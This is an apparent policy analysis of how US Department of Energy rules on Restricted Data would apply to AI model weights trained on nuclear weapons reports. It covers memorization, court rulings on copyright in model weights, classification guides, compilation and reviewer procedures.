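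Trained weights could help someone confirm that a leak is genuine. Part 1045 forbids people with access to RD from confirming whether suspected RD in the open literature is classified or accurate, because confirmation can do more damage than the original disclosure. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a document that may be a forgery. If it obtained the weights and found that the model predicted the document unusually well, it would have some evidence that the document was genuine, even if the model never output the secret itself. The rule also leaves open whether that counts as revealing RD.

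### When generalization reveals a secret

The distinction between memorization and generalization is useful in many disputes about AI, but it gives a weapons laboratory less protection than it might seem to. Morris and colleagues define generalization as what a model learns about the process that produced its training data. For web pages, that process is mostly the way people write, but for weapons reports it includes how weapons work and how engineers design them, which is much of what RD is.

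Suppose a model trained on 500 reports about related components can predict the right dimensions for a component not covered in those reports. The model has not memorized those dimensions, but if they are classified, its answer is RD, and it learned to produce that answer from RD. Similarly, the five-coefficient curve can give the density at a pressure that the physicist never measured. An extraction test could miss this because it looks for matching text, while RD consists of facts.

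The third premise is therefore easiest to defend when a laboratory has fine-tuned a model repeatedly on a small classified collection with many duplicates. It is weaker when the classified text was a tiny, unrepeated part of an enormous training set, although the model might still retain facts from the text without retaining its exact sentences. A laboratory could also try to make the premise false for its own model by using unlearning after training or by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the weights.

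### How courts and a regulator have answered

Judges have already had to decide whether weights contain training data, mostly in copyright disputes. The most detailed answer is in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court's judgment of 11 November 2025 in GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA, a German music rights society, sued over nine song lyrics. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, and it produced clearly recognizable versions of the lyrics.

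The court held that the models contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under German copyright law. It did not require GEMA to identify a separate record of each song inside the model. The court compared the weights with an image format that scatters information throughout a file, and with MP3 files, which are legally copies even though compression discards part of the recording. It declined to decide exactly how memorization works, because it was enough that the models contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced.

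OpenAI argued that users can provoke almost any output, and illustrated this with thirteen small puzzles whose answers, strung together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court accepted that users can do this but found that GEMA's plain questions were nothing like the puzzles. A DOE reviewer would need to draw the same distinction, because if a cleared tester puts most of a secret into the question, the answer is poor evidence that the secret was in the weights.

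On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from storing six musical works, one of them only a chorus, as model parameters in Germany. The judgment records that the original audio files were not in the model as such. GEMA's side had entered the same prompt up to 176 times for one song to obtain its examples, so a single attempt might have missed what the model could produce.

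The Munich court's reasoning supports the view that scattered numbers can contain a text, but the court was applying copyright law, which protects the wording of a song and leaves the bare information free for anyone to use. It therefore did not object to a model's parameters absorbing information such as grammar, common terms and connections between meanings. The Atomic Energy Act, which DOE must apply, protects information however it is worded. A model that paraphrased every report without repeating a sentence might have a good defence in a copyright case, but it could still reveal RD.

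The High Court in London reached a different result on 4 November 2025, in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, argued that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were an "infringing copy" of its pictures. As Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* explains, the judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy and that exposure to Getty's pictures had altered the weights. But she found that the weights were not a copy, because they stored only patterns and features, not the pictures.

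The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because Getty did not claim that the model stored its pictures. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it argued that the weights were an infringing copy simply because of how Stability AI had made them. The judge rejected this and looked at what the weights contained. Part 1045's "contains or reveals" is also a test of content. DOE could decide to protect every model trained on RD as a precaution, but the definition of classified matter alone does not classify a file based on how it was made.

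Higher courts could overturn either judgment. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the OpenAI case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. German scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster's (2026) lecture slides cite one who finds it convincing at its core and another who objects that model parameters do not represent any particular work. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal (IPKat, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*), and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. One of the main issues in that appeal is whether an infringing copy must store the work.

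European privacy regulators have proposed a test that is closer to DOE's problem. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, must both be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

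Like the Atomic Energy Act, the Board's test protects information rather than its exact wording, and it covers both extracting data from the weights and obtaining it through queries. It also sets a threshold for effort and likelihood, which Part 1045 lacks. DOE could not adopt that threshold unchanged, because those most interested in a weapons laboratory's model would include foreign intelligence services, which could reasonably be expected to use far greater means than a person looking for someone's home address. A chance of disclosure that is insignificant for an address might also be unacceptable for a weapon design.

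None of these decisions binds DOE. The courts and the Board are foreign and were applying copyright and privacy law to commercial products, while US officials decide what is RD under the Atomic Energy Act. GEMA also had to convince a court that the models contained its lyrics, whereas a laboratory must protect weights that might contain RD even if no one has proved that they do. DOE cannot classify new information as RD if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret, but this rule does not release a file that might contain information already classified as RD.

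## Classification guides and what a guide topic for weights would have to say

Most DOE reviewers can only apply the classification guides, so a reviewer who receives a weights file needs a guide topic that covers it before she can determine whether it contains or reveals Restricted Data (RD).

### What a guide contains

The Code of Federal Regulations defines a guide as a written record of detailed instructions that "explicitly identifies whether specific information is classified". A guide usually covers one system, plan, project or programme. Each entry, called a topic, describes a piece of information and gives its classification status. If the information is classified, the topic also gives its level and category and, for National Security Information (NSI), how long it stays classified.

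Guides also list unclassified information. A draft of the Department of Energy's *Manual for Identifying Classified Information*, an older set of internal instructions, required guidance to identify both the classified and the unclassified elements of a subject. The guidance also had to name the official who approved it, the people allowed to use it and a contact for questions. A reviewer needs the unclassified topics because she has to base a decision to declassify a document on a guide. If the guide listed only classified information, she would have to guess whether an omission was deliberate.

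Outsiders cannot see even the unclassified guides, so the closest published wording is a list of presumptions in Part 1045, which officials use as a starting point for decisions about new information. Several of them presume that some information about a subject is classified and other information about the same subject is not.

| Subject | Generally presumed unclassified | Generally presumed RD |
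|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Physical and chemical properties at standard temperature and pressure | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if mainly useful for weapons work |
| Production of nuclear material | General descriptions of the processes | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not share or need |
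| Explosive yield | The yield range of a US nuclear test | The specific yield of a weapon |

A topic in a real guide would be narrower than these and would add a classification level. But it would still describe a fact, which a reviewer can compare with a sentence in a report, and a weights file has no sentences. If a model stated the yield of a particular weapon, a reviewer could use the topic on that yield to classify the answer, but not to find out whether the file could produce it.

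### How DOE writes and maintains its guides

The Department of Energy (2022) reviewed its guidance on National Security Information (NSI) and counted 128 guides. Of these, 88 contained a total of 3,374 NSI topics, an average of about 38 per guide. The review did not count topics on Restricted Data, so the total number of topics is higher. DOE keeps a separate guide for each subject because people cleared for one subject may have no need to know about another. A model trained on a laboratory's whole archive could fall under dozens of guides.

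The review found no need for new guides. DOE completed it on 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what DOE has since decided about weights.

An analyst in the Office of Classification writes each guide with a working group of technical experts and classification staff from the affected sites. If several agencies share a subject, each signs the final version. The director of the office approves all DOE guidance. The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), the order that governs the department's own classification work, also requires NNSA's classification officer to agree to guidance on information that NNSA is responsible for. A topic on models trained on weapon designs would almost certainly need that agreement, which would give NNSA a say in the rule for models that its own laboratories want to build.

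DOE must review every guide that covers nuclear information at least once every five years, and declassify anything in it that no longer meets the standard for classification. A laboratory that retrained a model every three months could produce 20 sets of weights between reviews. For quicker changes, DOE issues *classification bulletins*, short guides on a single point, and adds their contents to the full guide at the next revision.

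DOE also attaches background data to its topics, including the reason for the classification, the history of the wording and links to related topics in other guides. One item, the *keystone*, identifies the specific information a topic exists to protect. Suppose the keystone is the time guards take to reach a storage building. Separate topics might classify the patrol schedule, the location of the guard post and the results of a timed drill, since each would help an intruder estimate the response time.

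Anyone drafting a topic on weights would have to name its keystone. The weights themselves would be a poor choice, because they matter only for what somebody can learn from them. If a model was trained on measurements of one alloy, the keystone would be those measurements, but a topic for a model trained on twenty thousand reports would depend on every keystone behind those reports. DOE could instead create a new keystone for a model's ability to produce a weapon design on request, but it is debatable whether an ability counts as information under Part 1045.

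### What happens when no topic fits

DOE may already have a topic on weights in a guide that outsiders cannot see. If it does not, a reviewer may not improvise one. Section 1045.135 requires these steps:

1. The reviewer looks for a guide, a bulletin or a suitable source document whose classified portions are marked. If she finds none, she contacts her agency's RD management official, who runs its nuclear classification programme.
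2. If that official knows of no other guidance, he or she forwards the matter to the Director of the Office of Classification.
3. Within 30 days, the director determines whether current guidance already classifies the information. If so, the director sends that guidance back.
4. If current guidance does not classify it, the director makes an initial determination and reports the result within 90 days of receiving the matter.

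Until the answer arrives, the agency must protect the matter as at least Secret/RD, or as Secret in one of the other two nuclear categories if that fits better. A laboratory that had trained a model only on Confidential reports would have to raise the model's protection to Secret once it made a referral. A model trained on unclassified reports would have to move to a classified network for up to three months. Some laboratories might prefer not to raise the question because of these requirements.

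The procedure works best when the question is whether a fact is secret. If a chemist discovers a new property of a material, the director can decide whether that property is secret. Everybody already knows that the facts in the laboratory's twenty thousand weapons reports are secret. The director could correctly reply within 30 days that existing guides cover those facts, but the reviewer still wouldn't know whether the file reveals them.

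Under section 1045.115, where no guidance exists, the director determines either that information is RD "or that the matter contains RD", so the director could rule on the weights file itself. But the rule does not specify what a laboratory must send. The director's staff can review a report on its own, but to review a model they would need a computer able to run it and probably a record of what went into its training.

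### The first decision would become policy

Part 1045 requires the Office of Classification to put initial determinations into guides "as appropriate". A bulletin could carry a decision about one laboratory's model to all the others within months. The wording of the director's reasons would then matter more than the result.

Suppose the director finds that the first model contains RD. If the stated reason is that the laboratory trained it on RD, every other model trained on RD is classified too. If the reason is that the model reproduced a classified page, other laboratories may argue that their models are unclassified until someone extracts a classified page from them. If the reason is that the model gives expert answers about weapons, the decision could apply to models that have never been on a classified network.

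DOE normally settles such choices in working groups, and it says writing guidance often takes a long time. A referral allows only 90 days and concerns whichever model arrived first, which might be an unusual one. The director could limit the decision to that file and issue no bulletin, but the next laboratory would then ask the same question, and so would the first laboratory each time it retrained its model. After a few such referrals, the director's decisions would amount to an unwritten policy.

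### Association and compilation

Unclassified facts can become classified when someone puts them together. Part 1045 provides for this in two ways.

*Association* concerns two or more facts that make a classified statement when combined in a specific way. For example, a hypothetical laboratory may acknowledge that it has a project called Juniper and that it is redesigning a certain component. If the connection is secret, a memo stating that Juniper is the redesign project is classified, even though neither fact is classified on its own.

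*Compilation* concerns a large number of items, often similar, whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to merit classification. For example, ten years of delivery notes for boxes of parts, sorted by date and part number, might show how many weapons a plant had built, even though a single note may reveal nothing.

Both rules can also raise the level of facts that are already classified, so a large enough collection of Secret reports could become Top Secret.

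| | Association | Compilation |
|---|---|---|
| What someone combines | Two or more different facts | A large number of often similar items |
| What makes the result classified | The statement that the facts make together | Value added by selection, arrangement or completeness |
| Who decides for RD | An RD derivative classifier | An RD derivative classifier if a guide topic applies; otherwise the Director of the Office of Classification |
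| Marking of individual portions | Optional; each portion of the association takes the level and category of the whole | Never |

Under the Department of Energy's 2014 order, reviewers classify associations using existing guide topics, so a topic must already list the connection between Juniper and the component as secret. For compilations of Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) that no topic covers, an official in the Department of Defense can also decide whether they are classified.

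Nobody may mark the separate portions of a compilation, because no single portion makes the compilation classified. A delivery note, for example, is as harmless inside the collection as outside it. For the same reason, DOE's order requires the document to carry a notice forbidding its use as a source for classifying anything else. Without the notice, a reviewer might wrongly mark a delivery note Secret because it was copied from a Secret compilation.

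### Is training a form of compilation?

The compilation rule seldom affects the category of a model trained on weapons reports. If the weights contain RD, they are already RD, and compilation could only raise their level. The rule matters more for models trained on large amounts of unclassified material.

The wording of the rule gives some support to treating training as compilation. A weights file is matter, and a laboratory that trains a model on its whole archive has selected the reports and aimed for completeness. Training also makes the contents more useful, since a user can ask one question and get an answer drawn from hundreds of reports. The rule's consequences also suit weights. It forbids marking individual paragraphs, and a file of numbers has none to mark. If no guide topic applies, a single official decides, so laboratories would not get conflicting answers from their own reviewers.

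The compilation rule is hard to apply to weights because a compilation still contains its pieces. Anyone who opens the box of delivery notes can read every one, but training may preserve some reports almost word for word and leave little trace of others. A model that retained a tenth of an archive would hardly be complete, and a reviewer could not tell from the file which tenth it had kept. The rule also requires the combination to add enough value to merit classification, and someone has to show that the file under review meets this requirement. A badly trained model might be less useful than an ordinary search tool running on the same reports.

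Treating all training as compilation would also make the rule apply much more widely. Any university library has collected a large number of similar pieces of information, and so has any developer who trains a model on thousands of published nuclear engineering papers.

On balance, the objections are stronger, because training only sometimes produces a compilation. DOE could reasonably classify a particular model as a compilation after showing what the model adds to its sources, but the size of the training collection would not justify this by itself.

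If DOE classified a model this way, the model's answers would not automatically be classified, because the weights could not serve as a source document. A reviewer would have to look up the facts in each answer. An answer that consisted of one unclassified fact would stay unclassified, so the model would be easier to use than one whose outputs were all automatically classified.

### A model trained only on unclassified reports

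Suppose another laboratory trains a model on twenty thousand reports that reviewers have already found to be unclassified, including purchase records, maintenance logs and conference papers. A cleared tester asks the finished model three questions.

She first asks when a certain furnace was last repaired. One of the maintenance logs gives the date, and the model repeats it. The answer is unclassified because the log is unclassified and the answer doesn't depend on combining reports.

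She then asks which project is redesigning the component, and the model answers that it is Juniper. No report makes that connection. One mentions Juniper's budget code, and another charges work on the component to the same code. If a guide lists the connection as secret, the printed answer is classified by association. The status of the weights is harder to settle. In a memo, an author has combined the two facts, but a model combines them only when somebody asks. If the mere possibility of a combination were enough, the reviewer would have to consider every pair of facts that the model might connect. Ten thousand facts make almost 50 million pairs:

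10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000

She could not check every association, only the much smaller number listed in the guides she has permission to see.

Last, she asks the model to estimate how quickly the laboratory is producing the component, and it gives a good estimate based on thousands of purchase records. This is the strongest case for treating the model as a classified compilation. But the reviewer should first ask whether the twenty thousand reports would already be classified when kept together in one folder. If so, the laboratory had a classified compilation before it trained anything. If not, the director would have to explain what training added.

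One test would be to give one group of cleared analysts the reports and an ordinary search tool, give another group the model, and compare what each group worked out in a day. If the group with the model learned far more, the model would have added something. Part 1045 mentions selection, arrangement and completeness but not speed, so it is unclear whether a model that only saves time would qualify, though the director might count it as a better arrangement.

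A model of this kind will often be unclassified, but the status of its training reports does not guarantee it. A finding that the weights are unclassified would not make them public either. According to the Department of Energy's draft manual, other controls can still apply to unclassified information, such as the restrictions on sensitive details about the security of nuclear facilities.

### Open literature may still contain RD

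Training only on published work would not let a laboratory avoid all this under Part 1045, because a published paper may contain information that is still RD. Anyone with access to RD who puts potentially classified information from the open literature into new matter must have the new matter reviewed. An RD derivative classifier can review matter that will stay inside the government, but if the laboratory wants to publish it, the Director of the Office of Classification or a DOE official with delegated authority must review it.

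The rule covers only information that might be RD, so nobody has to check a collection of recipes, but the laboratory still has to find the pages that do need checking. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is about 20 billion pages of 750 tokens each. A reviewer reading one page a minute, day and night, would need about 38,000 years to finish.

The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2026) lists subjects and words that may indicate nuclear secrets in a document. To narrow the search, a program could scan the training text for those words and pass the matching pages to reviewers. This would work if the laboratory had assembled the text itself, but a laboratory that had downloaded a finished model would probably not have the training text, since many developers do not release it.

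If the laboratory removes the suspect pages from a public collection and publishes the filtered version, anyone can compare the two and find the pages that DOE's reviewers thought might contain secrets. Revealing which pages were removed could break the rule against confirming suspected RD, so the laboratory would have to protect the filtered collection, or at least the record of what it removed.

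### Three invented topics

A guide topic for weights would have to identify the files it covers. One training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way, and the last may reveal classified information that the first does not. The topic would also have to cover LoRA adapters stored in separate files, since an adapter may contain everything the model learned from the classified reports.

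The topics below are invented for this discussion and do not come from any DOE guide. Each uses a different test.

| Invented topic | Wording |
|---|---|
| Training source | Weights of a model trained on matter containing RD: classified at the highest level and category of that matter. Weights of any other model: unclassified. |
| Demonstrated disclosure | Weights of a model from which a cleared tester has obtained RD: classified at the level and category of the information obtained. Weights of a model that has passed an approved test: unclassified. |
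| Subject area | Weights of a model built to answer questions about nuclear weapon design: Secret/RD. Weights of any other model: unclassified. |

Applied to the same five models, they give very different results.

| Model | Training source | Demonstrated disclosure | Subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon-design model trained on classified reports, which reproduces a classified page | Classified | Classified | Classified |
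| A weapon-design model trained on the same reports, from which testers obtain nothing | Classified | Unclassified | Classified |
| A materials model trained on the same reports, which reproduces a classified page | Classified | Classified | Unclassified |
| A physics model trained on public papers, which calculates a classified value | Unclassified | Classified | Unclassified |
| A laboratory museum's model, trained on declassified histories, which explains early weapon designs to visitors | Unclassified | Unclassified | Classified |

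The topic on training source is the easiest to apply, because a reviewer needs only an accurate list of the training files. But it can classify too much, since one Top Secret report among twenty thousand would make the whole file Top Secret even if training left no recoverable trace of that report. It also misses secrets that a model derives from unclassified material, as the physics model does.

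The word "containing" also matters a great deal. Since published papers may contain RD that nobody has marked, the topic could classify a public model because of a few web pages that no reviewer has seen. Changing the wording to "marked as containing RD" would make the topic workable, but it would not cover unmarked RD. A laboratory might also train a new model on a classified model's answers, after reviewers had judged each answer unclassified. The new weights would be unclassified under either wording, even if many small hints in the answers together revealed something secret.

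Demonstrated disclosure is closer to the legal question of whether the file reveals RD, but it depends on the skill of the testers. If they obtain a Secret fact but miss a Top Secret one, the file gets the wrong level, and if they miss both, it gets no protection. The error may become apparent only after release, when a better questioner succeeds and the laboratory cannot recall the copies. The topic can also classify too much. A tester's own question may supply most of the secret, and the topic would classify the physics model's weights because of a calculation that a good physicist could do from the same papers.

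The subject-area topic needs neither training records nor tests, but it performs worst of the three. A reviewer using it would classify the museum's model, which contains only what DOE has already declassified, and release the materials model, which reproduces a classified page. The team on the unclassified network originally asked for that kind of model because it was good at materials questions. A laboratory could also change a model's status just by describing its purpose differently. DOE treats subject areas more cautiously in its key word list, where a match is a reason to look at a document, and it warns users that the list will not help them determine what is classified.

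DOE could use more than one of these tests, since a guide can contain several topics on the same subject. It could classify weights by their training source at first and allow their release after they pass an approved test. That would protect the materials model from the day the laboratory trained it, but it would not cover the physics model. Any secret that the testers missed would also be released with the weights.

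## What a derivative classifier can do with a weights file

Even if DOE had a guide topic for weights, a person would still have to apply it to a particular file and sign the result. That person is usually a derivative classifier, a trained employee who knows the subject and uses the guides to decide what is classified. Part 1045 limits what derivative classifiers may do throughout the government, and DOE Order 475.2B, issued in 2014, adds limits for DOE and its contractors.

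The Department of Energy (DOE) may have recently revised or cancelled Order 475.2B. Its web page lists the order as current and last updated in October 2014, but Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that DOE had revised or cancelled about 58 directives by 13 August 2026. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the directives in that laboratory's contract, shows that several security orders were removed on 18 August and a new one on safeguards and security was added. Even if DOE has cancelled Order 475.2B, a laboratory whose contract includes its requirements must follow them until the contract changes.

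### Reviewers and their limits

A derivative classifier can decide whether a new or unmarked document is classified, and she can raise the level of a document that somebody marked too low. She must first pass an examination and receive a written appointment. The appointment lists the subjects she may review, such as nuclear weapon design or gas centrifuges, and the organization whose documents she may review. She cannot delegate this authority, and anyone filling in for her does not acquire it. She must retrain every two years. If she misses the deadline, she cannot review anything until she has retrained, and if she still has not done so after another 90 days, the official who appointed her must end the appointment.

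A derivative classifier may not declassify anything unless she has also been appointed as a derivative declassifier. The Director of the Office of Classification appoints declassifiers for most of DOE, and NNSA's classification officer appoints them for NNSA. A declassifier needs a relevant degree or work experience, and must pass an examination from the Office of Classification at every retraining. The official who appoints a derivative classifier decides whether her retraining includes a test.

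Each site that produces classified documents has a classification officer, who runs the local programme. The officer appoints the site's derivative classifiers, sends them new guidance within 60 days of receiving it, and checks a sample of decisions every year. If an employee wants to publish a document on a classified subject, the officer must review it or delegate the review in writing to a derivative classifier.

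The number of reviewers depends on the decision.

| Decision under DOE's order | Who makes it | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a new or unmarked document is classified | Derivative classifier | One |
| Raise the level or category | Derivative classifier | One |
| Lower the level or category | Derivative declassifier | One |
| Declassify a document marked RD | A derivative classifier or declassifier, then a different derivative declassifier | Two |
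| Prepare a version with the classified parts removed | The same two people as for declassification | Two |

Both people who declassify a document must know its subject. 10 CFR Part 1045 allows a derivative classifier to lower the level of RD matter, for example from Secret to Confidential, if a guide supports it. DOE's order is stricter, so a Defense Department reviewer might be able to do this alone when a reviewer with the same training at a DOE laboratory could not.

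A reviewer must not face a penalty for a reasonable mistake within her authority, but she can lose her appointment and face discipline if she knowingly or negligently classifies something outside it. A reviewer appointed only for weapon design therefore has good reason to refuse a weights file that also covers centrifuges and guard forces.

### An unauthorized reviewer at Los Alamos

DOE treats the authority to make a decision as separate from whether the decision is correct. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022) describes an employee at Los Alamos National Laboratory who reviewed documents without having been appointed to do so. An anonymous caller complained in June 2021 that the employee had impersonated a reviewer for more than a year.

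The employee seems to have made an honest mistake. A manager had shown the employee an unofficial list of reviewers that included the employee's name. The employee had also taken a course called Email Derivative Classifier and believed it was enough, but it only authorizes people to classify emails. Los Alamos searched for everything the employee had reviewed and found five documents, and an authorized reviewer concluded that all five were marked correctly. No information had leaked, but the laboratory found that the employee had broken its rules.

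Los Alamos had two online systems for requesting a review, and both offered only authorized reviewers. But documents meant to stay inside the laboratory did not have to go through either system, and many were also missing from the pool for the annual sample. An unauthorized reviewer could therefore sign an internal document with little chance of discovery. The inspectors also criticised the annual security training because employees could skip the material and go straight to the test. DOE's own evaluators found in 2017 that the laboratory had too few classification staff, but by August 2021 they considered the staffing sufficient.

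The inspectors made four recommendations, including periodic checks of internal documents. NNSA accepted them all and promised that a wider annual sample would be complete by 30 September 2022.

Most checkpoints would resemble the documents that these checks missed. A training team might save hundreds of them and share a few with colleagues on the same classified network, without planning to publish any. If the laboratory's systems for tracking reviews were built for reports, people might not notice that a checkpoint lacked a valid signature.

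Los Alamos already gives some employees authority over a single format, email, so a laboratory could train reviewers specifically for weights. They would still need to know the subjects the model had learned.

### An ordinary report

An engineer at a weapons laboratory writes a 40-page report on how a component behaved in a test. Until someone reviews it, the report is a working paper. She dates it, writes "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the cover, and marks every page with the highest classification level and category the report might contain. She needs no special authority to do this.

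A draft needs a formal review once it is permanently filed, goes more than 180 days without a change, or is released outside the "originating activity". That term covers the people developing the document, whether they are an organization, a working group or two colleagues. It also covers coordination for a classification review, so sending the draft to a reviewer does not trigger the requirement.

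The derivative classifier compares the report's statements with the guide topics and finds that a dimension on page 12 is Secret/RD. She marks the report accordingly and adds a standard warning that it contains Restricted Data. A block on the front page gives her name and position, along with the guide's short title, date and office. Anyone who doubts the decision can look up the guide or ask her. She does not have to mark each paragraph separately, because portion marking is optional for RD.

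Thirty years later, a historian requests the report. Reviewers go through it line by line and bracket whatever is still classified. They must bracket enough that nobody can reconstruct the secret from the remaining text. They can bracket unclassified words only if those words would reveal the secret or are "inextricably intertwined" with it. On paper, they use an erasable pencil so that the first and second reviewers can easily resolve disagreements.

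An employee then cuts the bracketed passages out of a copy and destroys them, and another person checks the result against the bracketed version. If the historian wants an electronic copy, the method approved in the 2014 order is to scan the redacted pages to a PDF.

If DOE has since declassified the dimension, two reviewers can declassify the whole report. They strike through the old markings, leaving them legible, and add their names and positions, the guide they used, and the date. They have 75 days to notify the report's author or custodian, who must tell everyone known to hold a copy.

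### The same steps for a checkpoint

The early steps work reasonably well for a model trained on the laboratory's twenty thousand reports. If the most sensitive report is Secret/RD, the team can treat each checkpoint as a Secret/RD working paper from the moment the training program saves it, and nobody has to understand the weights to do this.

Part 1045 also partly addresses the fact that a weights file has no pages to mark. For special formats such as photographs, flash drives and tapes, it requires the standard markings only "to the extent practicable", but both a person holding the object and a person with access to its contents must be able to tell that it contains RD. The team could label the drive and program the software that loads the model to display a warning. A recipient might load the file with different software, so the team should also put the classification level in the file's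 name and in the descriptive text stored with the weights.

The 180-day limit is harder to apply. A saved checkpoint does not change, so its 180 days begin when the program saves it. If the team saves one every day for a month and keeps them all, 30 files will need formal reviews about six months later. If the team overwrites a single file whenever it retrains the model, each retraining restarts the 180 days. A model retrained every three months might never reach the limit, even if people used it every day for years.

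The team could avoid this result by treating every version as a new file. UCOR, a contractor at a DOE site, similarly tells its employees that adding information to a reviewed document creates a new document, which needs its own review. UCOR also requires a review when the information in a classified subject area turns out to be unclassified. If the team treated versions this way, even a week of further training on unclassified maintenance logs would produce a checkpoint that needed a new review.

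It is also unclear when a checkpoint leaves the originating activity. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained their prototype by exchanging weights. An originating activity can be a working group, so the three laboratories could argue that they form a single activity and that sending weights between them is not a release. They could then exchange weights as working papers for up to 180 days without a formal review. If each laboratory counted as a separate activity, every exchange would need a formal review.

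The procedure for reports stops working at the formal review, where the derivative classifier has no statements to compare with the guide. The lack of statements alone would not prevent a review, because DOE's order also covers "material", such as a machine part or an alloy. If the guide classifies the diameter of a part, she can measure it. But to examine a model she has to prompt it, and she cannot know whether she has used the right prompts.

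The order's bracketing rules are unhelpful for weights. They require reviewers to leave unclassified information outside the brackets unless it is inextricably intertwined with classified information. Since each weight affects the model's output on many subjects, reviewers would have to bracket the whole file, and the redacted version would be empty.

The approved method for electronic copies is even less suitable. A model with 8 billion weights would fill about 21 million pages if printed as eight-character numbers at 3,000 characters per page. Cutting out some of the numbers would damage the model unpredictably without reliably removing any particular fact.

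Unlearning methods change the weights instead of deleting some of them, so the result is more like a rewritten report than a redacted one. A reviewer checking a redacted report only needs to confirm that every bracketed passage is gone. No one can compare the original and changed weights this way, because no one has marked where the original weights hold the classified information.

A laboratory can cleanly remove a LoRA adapter from a model if the adapter is stored in a separate file. Part 1045 recommends something similar for reports, advising authors to put classified information in a separate addendum when it is important to make as much as possible public or to simplify handling. A laboratory could train one adapter on its unclassified reports and another on its classified ones, then share only the first. It would have to decide this before training, and train the first adapter without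 the second attached. The shared model would also lack the many unclassified facts in the classified reports.

### Reviewers for a model that covers many subjects

A laboratory's archive might cover twelve subjects, for each of which DOE appoints reviewers separately. If a report had a chapter on each subject, twelve reviewers could take one chapter each. They could also divide up by subject the questions they ask a model trained on the archive, but they would not be reviewing separate parts of the weights file. If the weapon-design reviewer obtained a classified answer, she could classify the whole file regardless of what the others found. Finding the file unclassified would require all twelve reviewers to agree, and that finding would still not cover any subject that none of them knew.

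To declassify the file after someone had marked it RD, DOE would need two people who knew each subject, at least one of them a derivative declassifier. That could take 24 people, or fewer if some knew several subjects. Some might also see information they had no need to know, since a centrifuge expert who asked the model about rotor materials might get an answer drawn from a warhead report.

Reviewers' appointments also limit whose documents they can review. The classification officer at a DOE field office can appoint someone to classify another organization's documents, but only if that organization's classification officer agrees. The three laboratories that trained the prototype would first have to settle whose document it was. They could avoid the problem by appointing a joint panel before training started and agreeing in writing that each laboratory would accept the panel's findings.

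DOE can address missing expertise by appointing more people or broadening their authority, but adding reviewers would not solve the harder problem that a weights file has no lines of text for them to read.

### Reviewing weights from source documents

A derivative classifier who has no suitable guide topic can sometimes use a source document instead. If a paragraph in an old report is marked Secret/RD and a new memo repeats it, she can classify the memo based on that marking. Within DOE, she needs her classification officer's permission to do this for RD.

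A reviewer could use a source document to classify a weights file. If the model reproduces a paragraph from an old report almost word for word, the reviewer has good evidence that the file contains it, and the report shows the paragraph's level. But under Part 1045, a source document must have portion markings, which are optional for RD. A laboratory may therefore have thousands of reports marked Secret/RD on the cover that cannot serve as sources. If the reviewer finds several suitable reports, she can write "Multiple Sources" on the file, but a list of them must accompany every copy.

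Reviewers can use source documents to classify RD matter or raise its level, but Part 1045 forbids them to lower its level on that basis. Declassification decisions must also rest on guides. Suppose a cautious reviewer marked a checkpoint Secret/RD because she did not know exactly what the team had trained it on. Even if the team then proved that every report in the training collection was only Confidential, no reviewer could use those reports as the basis for lowering the checkpoint's level.

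The same caution explains why DOE requires one signature to classify a document and two to declassify it, because reviewers can correct an unnecessary marking later but cannot take back a published secret. For reports, this caution adds only modest work, since the second reviewer can read the same pages and find a guide topic for each statement. For weights, reviewers have the least evidence for declassification, the decision that requires more people and a firmer basis.

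The first formal review of a checkpoint matters a great deal. If a derivative classifier with authority over all the checkpoint's subjects finds no RD in it, her signature alone clears it for use inside the government, but two people have to agree to reverse an RD marking. A reviewer without a clear guide topic is likely to mark the file RD or send it to the Office of Classification, because she will get little credit for releasing it and a lot of blame if the release is a mistake.

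These rules could make it easier to retrain a model than to declassify it. If a laboratory removed the classified reports from its collection and trained a new model from public weights, the result would be a new document that one derivative classifier could review. If it instead tried to remove the secrets from the classified checkpoint by unlearning, DOE would probably treat the result as a redacted version and require two reviewers. The extra scrutiny makes sense because the checkpoint originally contained RD. Retraining takes more computing time, but it gives the reviewer a list of training files to check.

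### Requests from the public

A member of the public who wanted the weights could ask for a mandatory declassification review or file a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request, but each route has a different obstacle.

A requester seeking mandatory review has to describe the file well enough for DOE to find it with reasonable effort. "The model that Los Alamos trained on its weapons archive in 2026" might be enough, but if the laboratory kept 300 checkpoints, the requester would need to say which one.

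The larger obstacle is the exemption for weapon design records that contain no NSI. An official can see at a glance whether it covers a blueprint, but it covers a model trained on weapon reports only if the weights contain the designs, which is what the requester wants DOE to determine. DOE could assume that they do and refuse the request, but it would be relying on a finding that no reviewer had made.

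If the laboratory had included a few intelligence reports in the training collection and the weights retained something from them, the file would contain NSI and the exemption would no longer apply. DOE could then no longer refuse to consider a request, even though the file would contain a second kind of classified information.

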